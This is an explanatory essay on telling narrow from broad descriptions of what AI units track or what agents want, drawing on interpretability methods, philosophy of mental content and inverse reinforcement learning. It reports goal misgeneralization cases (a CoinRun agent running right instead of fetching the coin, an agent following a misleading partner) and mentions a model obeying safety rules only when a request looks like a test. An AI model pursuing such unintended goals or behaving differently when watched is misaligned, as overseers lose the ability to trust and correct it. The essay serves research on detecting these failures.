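# Choosing between narrow and broad descriptions of what an AI model tracks or wants

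## Why the same evidence fits a narrow and a broad description

A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI systems, learns its behaviour from examples. Its developers design the training process without deciding what the network learns from it. Anyone who wants to know what a trained model tracks or wants therefore has to infer it from evidence, and can easily describe it too narrowly or too broadly.

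Suppose a researcher is studying one unit in a language model, a component whose activity she can read as a number at each word or punctuation mark. She feeds the model fifty excerpts from shopping lists. The number stays near zero on the words and jumps on every comma, so she labels the unit a "comma detector". A colleague looks at the same results and labels it a "punctuation detector". Both labels fit the results because the excerpts happened to contain no other punctuation.

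Researchers use "feature" to mean a property that a model represents or computes, such as "is punctuation". The broad description, "punctuation", covers every case that the narrow one, "comma", covers, and more. The two are rival descriptions because both fit the evidence so far but predict different things on some possible input. An input on which their predictions differ, such as a question mark, is a separating input.

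Real units are messier. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, described a unit that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks. It could be a bridge unit that also responds a little to related landmarks, or a landmark unit that responds most strongly to the bridge. The study left both readings open and put little weight on very faint activity. Likewise, a very faint response to a question mark in the comma unit would be weak evidence for a broader description.

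### How two rivals can be related

Every comma is a punctuation mark, so each comma that activates a unit supports both "comma" and "punctuation" as descriptions of what the unit tracks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, with "punctuation mark" as the parent of "comma", "period" and "question mark". Testing more commas won't help a researcher choose between the two descriptions. Only punctuation marks other than commas can. If the unit doesn't activate on question marks, that rules out "punctuation" but doesn't establish "comma", because the unit might track both commas and semicolons.

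Other rival descriptions overlap, but neither is broader than the other. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries things, receives a number called the reward, and gradually does more of what earned it. The agent could have learned to go to yellow things or to diagonal lines. Both descriptions cover yellow diagonal lines, but each also covers things the other leaves out. To see which fit better, the team put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the same maze, and the agent usually went to the gem.

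Two descriptions can also name the same object but differ because one adds a condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes Monster Gridworld, a simple game in which the agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when it collides with a monster, and can pick up shields for protection. In the short training games, monsters were almost always around. An agent that collects shields in those games may be after shields in general, or only when monsters are near. The cases covered by the narrow description are still contained in the broad one, but the two differ in circumstance rather than object, so distinguishing them requires testing the agent without monsters, not with more kinds of shield. Such conditions are easy to overlook because few people think to write down something that never varied.

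### Rules, goals and finite evidence

The label "comma detector" attributes a rule to the unit, a claim about how its output depends on its input. "Wants the yellow gem" attributes a goal, an outcome that the behaviour is organised around. *General agents contain world models* (2025) takes the simplest goals to be desirable states of the world into which an agent steers its environment. Naming a goal helps an observer predict moves nobody has seen yet. If the usual corridor is blocked, an observer who knows that the agent is after the gem will expect a detour, while one who knows only that it "turns left at the second junction" has no basis for a prediction.

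Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that treating it as a rational agent with that belief or desire predicts what it does. By a standard like this, several goals can fit the same system at once. Shah and colleagues count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there, and they note that more than one goal may meet this test. Their definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally.

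Philosophers have long argued that finite evidence doesn't settle which rule someone is following. Saul Kripke illustrated this with addition in 1982, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the point to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Suppose a person who has never added any number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both rules. She cannot appeal to a disposition to add, because the sceptic will ask how she knows it is not a disposition to quus. If she practises with bigger numbers, the sceptic can simply raise the threshold. A model's training data correspond to her past sums, and Barman and colleagues argue that success on a finite set of unfamiliar test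 cases only adds more evidence of the same kind.

The argument is a limited guide to practice, because the record can fit both "plus" and "quus" without making them equally likely. Still, models do sometimes behave in a quus-like way. In addition tests that Barman and colleagues ran, models were close to perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the training data or environments. The inputs that separate a narrow description from a broad one are often of this kind.

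An AI's choices, like its answers to sums, can fit more than one description. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that picks between two treatments, A and B, and knows exactly how each turns out among its training patients. Two different inner models of the world fit those data equally well, because both give the same share of patients with each combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. Then every patient starts on a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one value. Under one model, B now works for four patients in five and A for one in five. Under the other, A works for four in five and B for two in five. An observer who knows what the AI is trying to achieve still cannot tell from its record which treatment it will pick. However, the paper's general theorem shows that behaviour in one environment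 partly determines behaviour in another. An observer can therefore sometimes rule out particular choices, more readily when the new condition was already common in training.

Someone watching an animal can assume that it cares about food, safety, fighting and mating, and infer its beliefs from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable list of goals for a language model, so the observer has to guess at its beliefs and goals together.

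### Goal misgeneralization

Sometimes two goals fit the training equally well, and the model learns the wrong one. In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, an agent playing the video game CoinRun had learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

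*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an example that nobody designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert partner did this correctly, so "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" earned the same reward. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward.

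Misgeneralization is easy to confuse with two other failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what the designers want. It also differs from a failure of ability, in which the agent has no coherent wrong goal. For example, when Shah and colleagues flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

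### Evidence from outside and from inside

Behavioural evidence comes from giving a model inputs and recording its outputs. It is easy to collect and requires no access to the model's internals, but it confounds what a model wants with what it can do. For example, an agent that never reaches a maze's exit may have no interest in the exit or may be bad at mazes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to examine a model's internals as well in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They also say that the field has no established method for reliably attributing goals.

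Looking inside a model means looking at its activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate a grid and used probes to recover roughly where the agent and its target were. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

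Causal evidence partly closes that gap because the researcher changes something inside the model and observes the effect. The crudest method is ablation, in which the researcher sets a unit's activity to zero, or to its average, and sees what the model can no longer do. If ablating the hypothetical unit impairs the model's handling of commas but not full stops, the narrow description gains support. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, since models often carry the same information along several routes.

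A swap test is more delicate. The researcher runs the model on a sentence with a comma and records the activity at one place. She then runs it on the same sentence with a semicolon, replaces the activity at that place with the recording, and lets the computation continue. If the output moves towards what the comma produced, the model was using a difference between the two marks. If the output doesn't change, even though the two sentences normally lead to different continuations, the model either represents the difference elsewhere or has a backup. Barez and colleagues discuss such tests as "activation patching" and "interchange interventions".

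All this presupposes a unit worth describing, and the raw units of a network often respond to several unrelated things at once. A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns the list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which most entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

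$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $f$ from going negative. Each entry is a latent. It has an activation on each input, and a direction that it writes into the rebuilt list. The number of latents is the dictionary size. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as it can:

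$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The squared term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The sparsity penalty increases with latent activity, so that the SAE uses few latents per input, and a larger $\lambda$ strengthens this penalty. The formula does not in itself favour a "punctuation" latent over a "comma" latent, and in bigger dictionaries broad latents tend to split into narrower ones or lose some of their cases to them.

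### What each mistake costs

If a description is too broad, people will expect behaviour that does not appear. For example, a developer who uses a "punctuation detector" to count punctuation will undercount badly if the unit fires only on commas. A description that is too narrow leaves out behaviour that does appear, so someone who removes a "comma detector" to stop a model writing run-on sentences may find that it no longer writes full stops either.

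Precision and recall measure these errors for labels on units. Precision is how often the unit fires on the cases a label covers, and recall is the share of the unit's firings that the label covers. Suppose half the punctuation marks in a text are commas. If the unit fires on exactly the commas, the label "punctuation" has perfect recall but 50% precision. If it fires on every punctuation mark, the label "comma" has perfect precision but 50% recall. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for such labels, describes both errors: overly broad labels generate examples on which the unit doesn't fire, and overly narrow ones miss examples on which it does.

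If a model has a harmful goal, describing that goal too narrowly is the more dangerous mistake, because people guard only against the cases they have described. When the goal is good, it is more dangerous to describe it too broadly. For example, saying that a model "follows safety rules" is falsely reassuring if it follows them only when a request looks like a test.

To tell narrow and broad descriptions apart, researchers first decide what would make one of them true. They then list the rival descriptions and weigh them before running any tests. They test how the model behaves in changed environments, then label its internal units at a suitable level of detail, and then intervene inside the model. If several descriptions pass every test, researchers still have to choose among them.

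## Deciding what would make a description true

Before a researcher can test whether a unit is a "comma detector" or a "punctuation detector", she has to know what kind of fact would make one description right. It could be a fact about which inputs activate the unit, how the rest of the model uses its output, or what the training rewarded, and these can favour different descriptions of the same unit. Philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed, when they asked what the signals in an animal's brain are about, usually with the frog as their example.

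### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and around a pond most such things are flies. Just before it snaps, its visual system produces a signal that might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Which meaning we choose determines when the frog is mistaken. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that someone flicks past it, the signal is wrong if it means "fly" but correct if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the pellet isn't food.

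The simplest theory is that a signal means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory, and in the 1980s he showed that it leaves no room for error, a flaw known as the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with a fox that, seen far off in poor light, triggers the brain state that dogs normally trigger. Although the viewer seems to have mistaken a fox for a dog, the theory implies that the state means "dog or fox", since both cause it, and that the viewer is therefore right. The theory turns any other apparent error into a correct answer in the same way, by adding its cause to what the signal means.

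Counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance, rules out the fox but still leaves several possible meanings. Even in perfect light, a dog affects the brain through an image on the retina, so "dog" and "retinal image of a dog" fit equally well. The restriction also gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "dog in good light".

Evolution looks like a more promising way to decide whether the frog's signal is about flies or black dots, but Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that it can't settle the question. Frogs that caught flies left more offspring, so perhaps the signal is about flies because catching flies is what it is for. But where the black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at dots catches exactly as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies, so the two are equally fit. To say that evolution selected frogs *for* snapping at flies is,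 he argues, partly a claim about a different pond, where most of the dots are pellets and frogs that snap at dots do badly. A human breeder's intentions could settle which description is right, but natural selection has no intentions. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The ones that fetch the best prices may also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind.

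Defenders of the evolutionary answer usually say that "selected for" is a claim about causes. Hearts pump and thump, but only pumping helped animals survive, so evolution selected hearts for pumping. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls this appeal to causes the most common reply to the problem. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, adds that a trait looks like the solution to a problem only under some descriptions, and that the biology of foraging depends on this.

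Selection history can distinguish a heart's function from side effects such as its thump, but it can't by itself settle what a frog's signal means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that spotting small dark things and swallowing nutritious ones both helped ancestral frogs survive. The frogs did the second by doing the first, so neither is a side effect. Anyone who uses history to determine what the signal means still has to say which of the two counts.

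### Which link counts

Fred Dretske starts with what a signal reliably goes with. In his strict sense a signal $R$ indicates a condition $C$ when, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

A doorbell indicates a visitor if, in its neighbourhood, it never rings without one. If squirrels started ringing doorbells there, the bell would stop indicating visitors. A brain signal represents what it has the function of indicating, and because things don't always perform their functions, the signal can be wrong.

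Dretske himself noticed a problem with this. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down into mud with little oxygen, and oxygen kills them. A bar magnet held nearby can lure them upwards to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the function of the bacteria's magnets is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but if their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they worked perfectly. The frog's signal is ambiguous in the same way. Dretske responded by requiring that the creature be able to learn. If it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, it isn't tracking any fixed list of cues, so that thing is the best candidate for what it represents. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies and stops learning. The requirement also seems to imply that innate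 perception can never be wrong, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having content at all.

Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. Here, the consumer is the frog's prey-catching system. She asks what had to be true on the past occasions when that system helped frogs survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so she takes the signal to mean "frog food". The signal only had to coincide with food often enough to be useful.

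Paul Pietroski tested this theory on imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

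Millikan accepts the result. She asks how else a tortoise could think "food this way", since nutritiousness is invisible and can't cause a perception. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than a nice view. That may be so, but it makes the flag case very hard to explain.

Karen Neander bases the signal's meaning on what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. Evolution selected the frog's visual system partly for going into a certain state when something small, dark and moving passed by. It never selected the system for responding to nutrition, because the system cannot detect nutrition, and nothing can be selected for a sensitivity it lacks. So the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". She adds a means-end condition to rule out the light on the retina as the meaning, since the frog responds to the light as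 a way of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Neander and Peter Schulte argue that this level of description fits the science of vision, according to which the brain represents visible surfaces before it represents anything hidden behind them.

Neander's theory allows for mistakes, although her frog makes none about the pellet. Without them, the theory would be no better than the crude causal one. The frog's signal would be wrong if something large and looming produced it, and frogs with certain brain damage do snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs. A bigger limitation is that Neander offers the account only for perception. This leaves open how to get from perception to more sophisticated thoughts, such as thoughts about tomorrow, which tomorrow can't have caused.

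Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, ignores history and compares the signal's present causes. Robert Cummins explains it in *Covariance II* using the example of a person who mistakes shrews for mice. Shrews trigger her "mouse" state only because they look like mice. If mice stopped triggering it, shrews would stop too. But if she learned to tell shrews from mice, shrews would stop triggering it and mice would continue to. The shrew connection depends on the mouse connection and not the other way round, so the state means "mouse" and the shrews are errors. For the frog, the test favours "small dark moving thing", because flies trigger the signal only by being small, dark and moving.

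Cummins doubts that the shrew connection depends on the mouse connection and not the reverse. For the shrew connection to fail along with the mouse connection, we have to imagine that a mousy look no longer triggers the state. For the mouse connection to survive without the shrew connection, we have to imagine instead that shrews no longer look mousy. If mice lost their mousy look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, shrews would still trigger the state. A defender can set a separate rule for each half of the test. Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to that, but he thinks the result no longer explains why the state means "mouse".

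He also describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has only practised on shrews. Her idea is of mice, since only a mouse will do, but neither its connection to mice nor its connection to shrews is more basic than the other. Fodor answers that only her current dispositions matter, however she acquired them.

None of these theories has won general agreement. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in a frog's signal having no single exact meaning, and David Papineau thinks this is to be expected in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. One unit in a language model is, if anything, simpler than a frog, so a researcher shouldn't assume that exactly one label for it is correct. The theories can still show her where to find support for each kind of label. Under Neander's approach, she would look at the inputs that the unit responds to, and under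 Millikan's, at the parts of the model that use its output.

### Rules

Kripke's "plus" and "quus" case raises the same question about rules. What fact makes it true that someone was adding, rather than following a rule that differs from addition once either number reaches 57? Her dispositions don't settle it, partly because she is disposed to make mistakes. As in the disjunction problem, counting whatever she would answer as correct would make mistakes impossible.

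Neander's point about sensitivity helps a little. If nothing in a network's method of adding depends on whether a number has reached 57, it is hard to see how training could have given the network a rule that changes at 57. But Kripke points out that any physical adder is finite and sometimes breaks down, and that we can call its wrong outputs breakdowns only if we have already decided that it was supposed to add.

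For example, Barman and colleagues trained networks that added well until the numbers got longer than those in training. One could describe such a network as a faulty adder, or as correctly following some other rule that matches addition on short numbers. The first description reflects what its developers trained it to do, while the second is the one to use for predicting what it will answer next.

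### Training as a history

A trained network has a past, though it has no biological ancestors. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank's network, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. When she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, the bank points to the network's training. Programmers took millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted the network until its outputs came close to the assessors' scores. With other training data, the same starting network could have ended up judging people's politics or their taste in films.

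The training history rules out politics, but it doesn't settle whether the model tracks "how creditworthy Lucie is" or "what score an assessor would have given her", because training always used the assessor's score as the measure of creditworthiness.

Philosophers use a story by Donald Davidson to ask whether training, like evolution, can determine what internal states are about. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman talks and behaves just as the original would, but he has no evolutionary past, so on a strictly evolutionary theory his brain states are about nothing. The same would be true of a language model's internal states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) favours Nicholas Shea's answer, which is that Swampman starts with no settled content but acquires it as he deals with the world,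 learns from feedback and develops habits that work. If learning can fix content, then a trained network's internal states can have content too.

This gives networks the right kind of history but doesn't pick out one level of description. Fodor's objection applies to any history in which two properties always occurred together, and training data contain many such pairs. Unlike natural selection, developers have something in mind, as the zinnia-grower does, but that settles only what they were selecting for. For example, the developers of the CoinRun agent had the coin in mind, but the agent learned to run right.

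A historical theory also implies that two networks with identical weights could represent different things because they acquired those weights differently, even though they would respond identically to every input. Engineers may find this implication odd.

Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that the internal patterns of large models grow more alike as the models get bigger and better, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to object that a match between two models' patterns can't show what either pattern is about. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more chance correlations between their activity and a given property. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the similarity between models disappeared. So when someone labels a unit, its correlation with commas is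 weaker evidence in a big model than in a small one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to check that a model uses the information a unit carries. They describe how the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised early attempts to read a language model's "beliefs" off its activity, arguing that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark then altered the states as well as reading them, to see whether the model's output changed accordingly. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true breakdown into parts. They think the best breakdown depends on what the researcher is trying to do, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level.

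### Does a goal have to be inside the system?

Everyone agrees that the frog has a signal inside it, even when they disagree about how to describe that signal. A goal might not correspond to anything inside the system in this way. By Dennett's standard, having a goal is little more than being predictable as a rational agent. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and it is useful for things that are too complicated to predict from their physics or design. A person playing against a chess program adopts it when she assumes that the program wants to win. Shah and colleagues' idea of a goal being "consistent with" a model's behaviour is similarly undemanding.

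Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a numerical version of this approach by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is doing its best to reach the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's goal is that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. More formally, they ask how anyone can distinguish a goal described by the conditions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ from one with a further condition $p_{n+1}$ added, which is a general form of the problem of narrow and broad descriptions. They also point out that no route is better than another in a maze without cheese, so wandering aimlessly there is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.

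They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong, because although observers choose which goals to compare, the system's behavior determines which goal predicts it better. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, "goes to yellow things" predicted the agent's behavior better than "goes to diagonal lines", regardless of who was observing.

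In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) take the opposite view, that a goal is an internal representation which controls behaviour and combines with other goals and new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will increase her distances gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she'll start stretching.

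Psychologists test whether a rat has a goal or a habit by letting it learn the way to water in a maze and then moving the water. A rat that soon stops going to the old place has a goal, while one that keeps going there has a habit. Until the water moved, "seeks water" and "takes the usual route" predicted the same behavior. So the internal view changes what one should expect, especially when goals combine. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Averaging its two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones, while combining the goals first would make it collect all three.

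Two descriptions of an internal goal can differ and still describe the same goal. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change the agent's preferences.

### Trying to read a task off the weights

If goals are inside a network, it should be possible to find them there. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this in a simple case by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. Each task was to sort points from its own pair of bell-shaped clouds, which a straight boundary could separate, so every network could succeed. They then used a second classifier to try to identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. It did no better than chance on networks it hadn't seen, and a non-linear classifier also failed.

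Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may be at fault. But they prefer a deeper explanation, that a network can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal can't be recognised from its weights.

The result is narrower than that explanation. These networks sorted points and had nothing to steer towards, so "goal" here means little more than "task". The second classifier was given only the weights, not the activity they produce on an input, which is what researchers usually probe. Arghal and colleagues, for instance, recovered a rough location for a language model's target from its activity. Anyone who had the two sets of points could probably have sorted the same networks by running each one on both sets and checking which task it got right. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to expect to read a goal from weights alone, at least by this method,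 but it is weak evidence that larger models have no goals inside them.

Rajcic and Søgaard's examples from biology may be more telling. They cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues of mice whose brains track their progress through a task. Such an animal could reliably reach its goal without representing the goal itself, and a researcher who looked only for a brain signal for "cheese" would miss what was guiding it.

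### Saying which kind of claim it is

A researcher should state whether her description is a claim about prediction, representation or training history, because the right level of description can differ among the three. For example, "it was trained to get the coin" is a true claim about the CoinRun agent's training history. "It runs right" is a better prediction of what the agent does once the coin is somewhere else, though either description works in the original levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Neither fact shows whether the agent represents the coin. To find out, a researcher would have to look for internal activity that tracks the coin's position, then check whether the agent's movements depend on that activity.

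People could disagree about the comma unit in the same way. Suppose it fires only on commas, but the rest of the model uses its output as a sign that a clause has just ended. Then "comma" correctly describes what activates the unit and "end of a clause" correctly describes what the model uses it for, so two researchers could keep arguing if they never said which they meant.

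## Listing the rivals and weighing them before testing

A researcher can only test the descriptions she has thought of. If she compares only "fetches the coin" with "runs right" in CoinRun, but the agent is really heading for the wall at the end of each level, her test may favour "runs right", and she will have no reason to doubt it. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their own agent was heading for the wall, because the coin always stood beside it in training. They ran further experiments before settling on "runs right".

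### Building the list

The list of rivals starts with whatever always accompanied reward in training or, for an internal unit, whatever always accompanied its activity. In CoinRun, these are the coin, the right-hand end and the wall. Properties that nearly always accompanied reward also belong on the list. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese lay somewhere in a region at the top right, not always in the corner itself. The agent still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

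Altering each candidate, for example by dropping a condition, can produce more rivals. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, imagine a model that must say whether two marked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In every "yes" training example, the points are opposite each other on one ring, and in every "no" example they are on separate rings. Dropping the condition about position leaves the rule "a path connects the two points", which also gets every training example right.

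Adding a condition makes a description narrower, as when "collects shields" becomes "collects shields when monsters are near". The researcher can find candidate conditions by listing everything that stayed the same throughout training, such as the size of the maze or the language of the text.

She can also replace a goal with the usual means of reaching it. Langosco and colleagues' game Keys and Chests rewards an agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that simply gathered keys did well. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, though half were useless. Finally, she can replace a property with its visible sign, so that "reaches the end of the level" becomes "reaches a tall wall", and "marks the end of a clause" becomes "marks a comma".

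It helps to write each rival as a score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels in which the true goal and its stand-in call for different behavior from levels in which they call for the same behavior, then scores agents by the stand-in's reward. This was hard for Keys and Chests, because "likes keys" doesn't specify how many keys are too many. The researchers settled for counting the keys an agent carried. No test level had more than three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent cared too much about keys. If nobody can find even a rough score for a rival, the rival is probably too vague to test.

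### Why behaviour can leave several goals standing

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually has many solutions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

They call one of them representational unidentifiability. If $R$ lists the reward for being in each state, then for any positive number $\alpha$ and any constant $c$,

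$$R' = \alpha R + c$$

leads to the same choices in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish them, but none needs to, because only the units differ. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward here. An agent that values every square equally has no reason to prefer any route, so anything it does is optimal, and no amount of observation strictly rules this out. In practice it is a poor explanation of an agent that takes the shortest path to the same square every time.

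Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that new environments can remove. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it only when this doesn't lengthen the trip. The narrow description "wants x" and the broad description "wants x or y" fit the agent's behavior equally well until someone moves the walls. In one new layout, the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding. Another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of their relative value.

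An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few. She would first pair up the squares and let the agent either stay on a square or switch to its partner. Its choices show which square in each pair it values more, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best square. She would find the worst square in the same way. Then, for every other square at once, she would offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was indifferent. The number of environments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of squares and $\varepsilon$ is the error she will accept. For 100 squares and an error of one hundredth of the range, she would need about 20 environments.

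Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over a real environment. They also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even with the best of the many methods they tried, the estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5.

All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour $\pi$ as the product of a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into actions:

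$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any behaviour can be explained by any reward, given a suitable planner (the process that turns a reward into actions). An agent that reliably fetches coins may want coins and plan well, or it may hate coins and plan so badly that it always ends up with them. Both explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so watching the agent for longer won't tell us which is right. Preferring the simpler explanation won't help either, since reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to assume something about the planner or the reward that we can't learn from observation.

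The argument is about human preferences, but it applies to any agent. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, since explanations that agree on every input make the same predictions. It matters more if someone later improves the agent's planning, because an agent that hates coins but plans badly would then start avoiding them.

### Weighing goals by how well they predict

Once there is a list, Bayes' rule gives a way to rank it. If $\tau$ is the path an agent took,

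$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here the prior $P(R)$ is how plausible the goal was before observing the path, and the likelihood $P(\tau \mid R)$ is how probable the path would be if the agent had that goal. The resulting posterior is how plausible the goal is given the path.

This assumes that the agent has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) also test that assumption in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system an agent if we describe it by what it pursues, and a device if we describe it by a table of responses. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A network that plays Go well is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win than as a long list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

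To compare them, Orseau and colleagues average the probability of a path over all the goals on a list, and separately over all the response tables:

$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d P(\tau \mid d)\,P(d)$$

If agents and devices start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{agt}(\tau)}{p_{agt}(\tau) + p_{dev}(\tau)}$$

Langosco and colleagues used this calculation to separate a wrong goal from a lack of ability. They scripted four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. They counted every reachable square as a possible goal, along with "wherever the goal is this time", and gave each the same prior probability. They assumed an agent usually makes one of the best moves towards its goal but sometimes makes a mistake. Their devices chose each move based only on the kind of cell in front of them.

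| Case | Path | $-\log p_{agt}$ | $-\log p_{dev}$ | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | Shortest path to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lack of ability | Random steps, unless it happens to cross a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

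A lower number in the middle columns means the description predicts the path better. In the top row, the gap of 15.1 means the path is about 3.6 million times more probable for an agent than for a device. The calculation assigns only the wandering path to a device.

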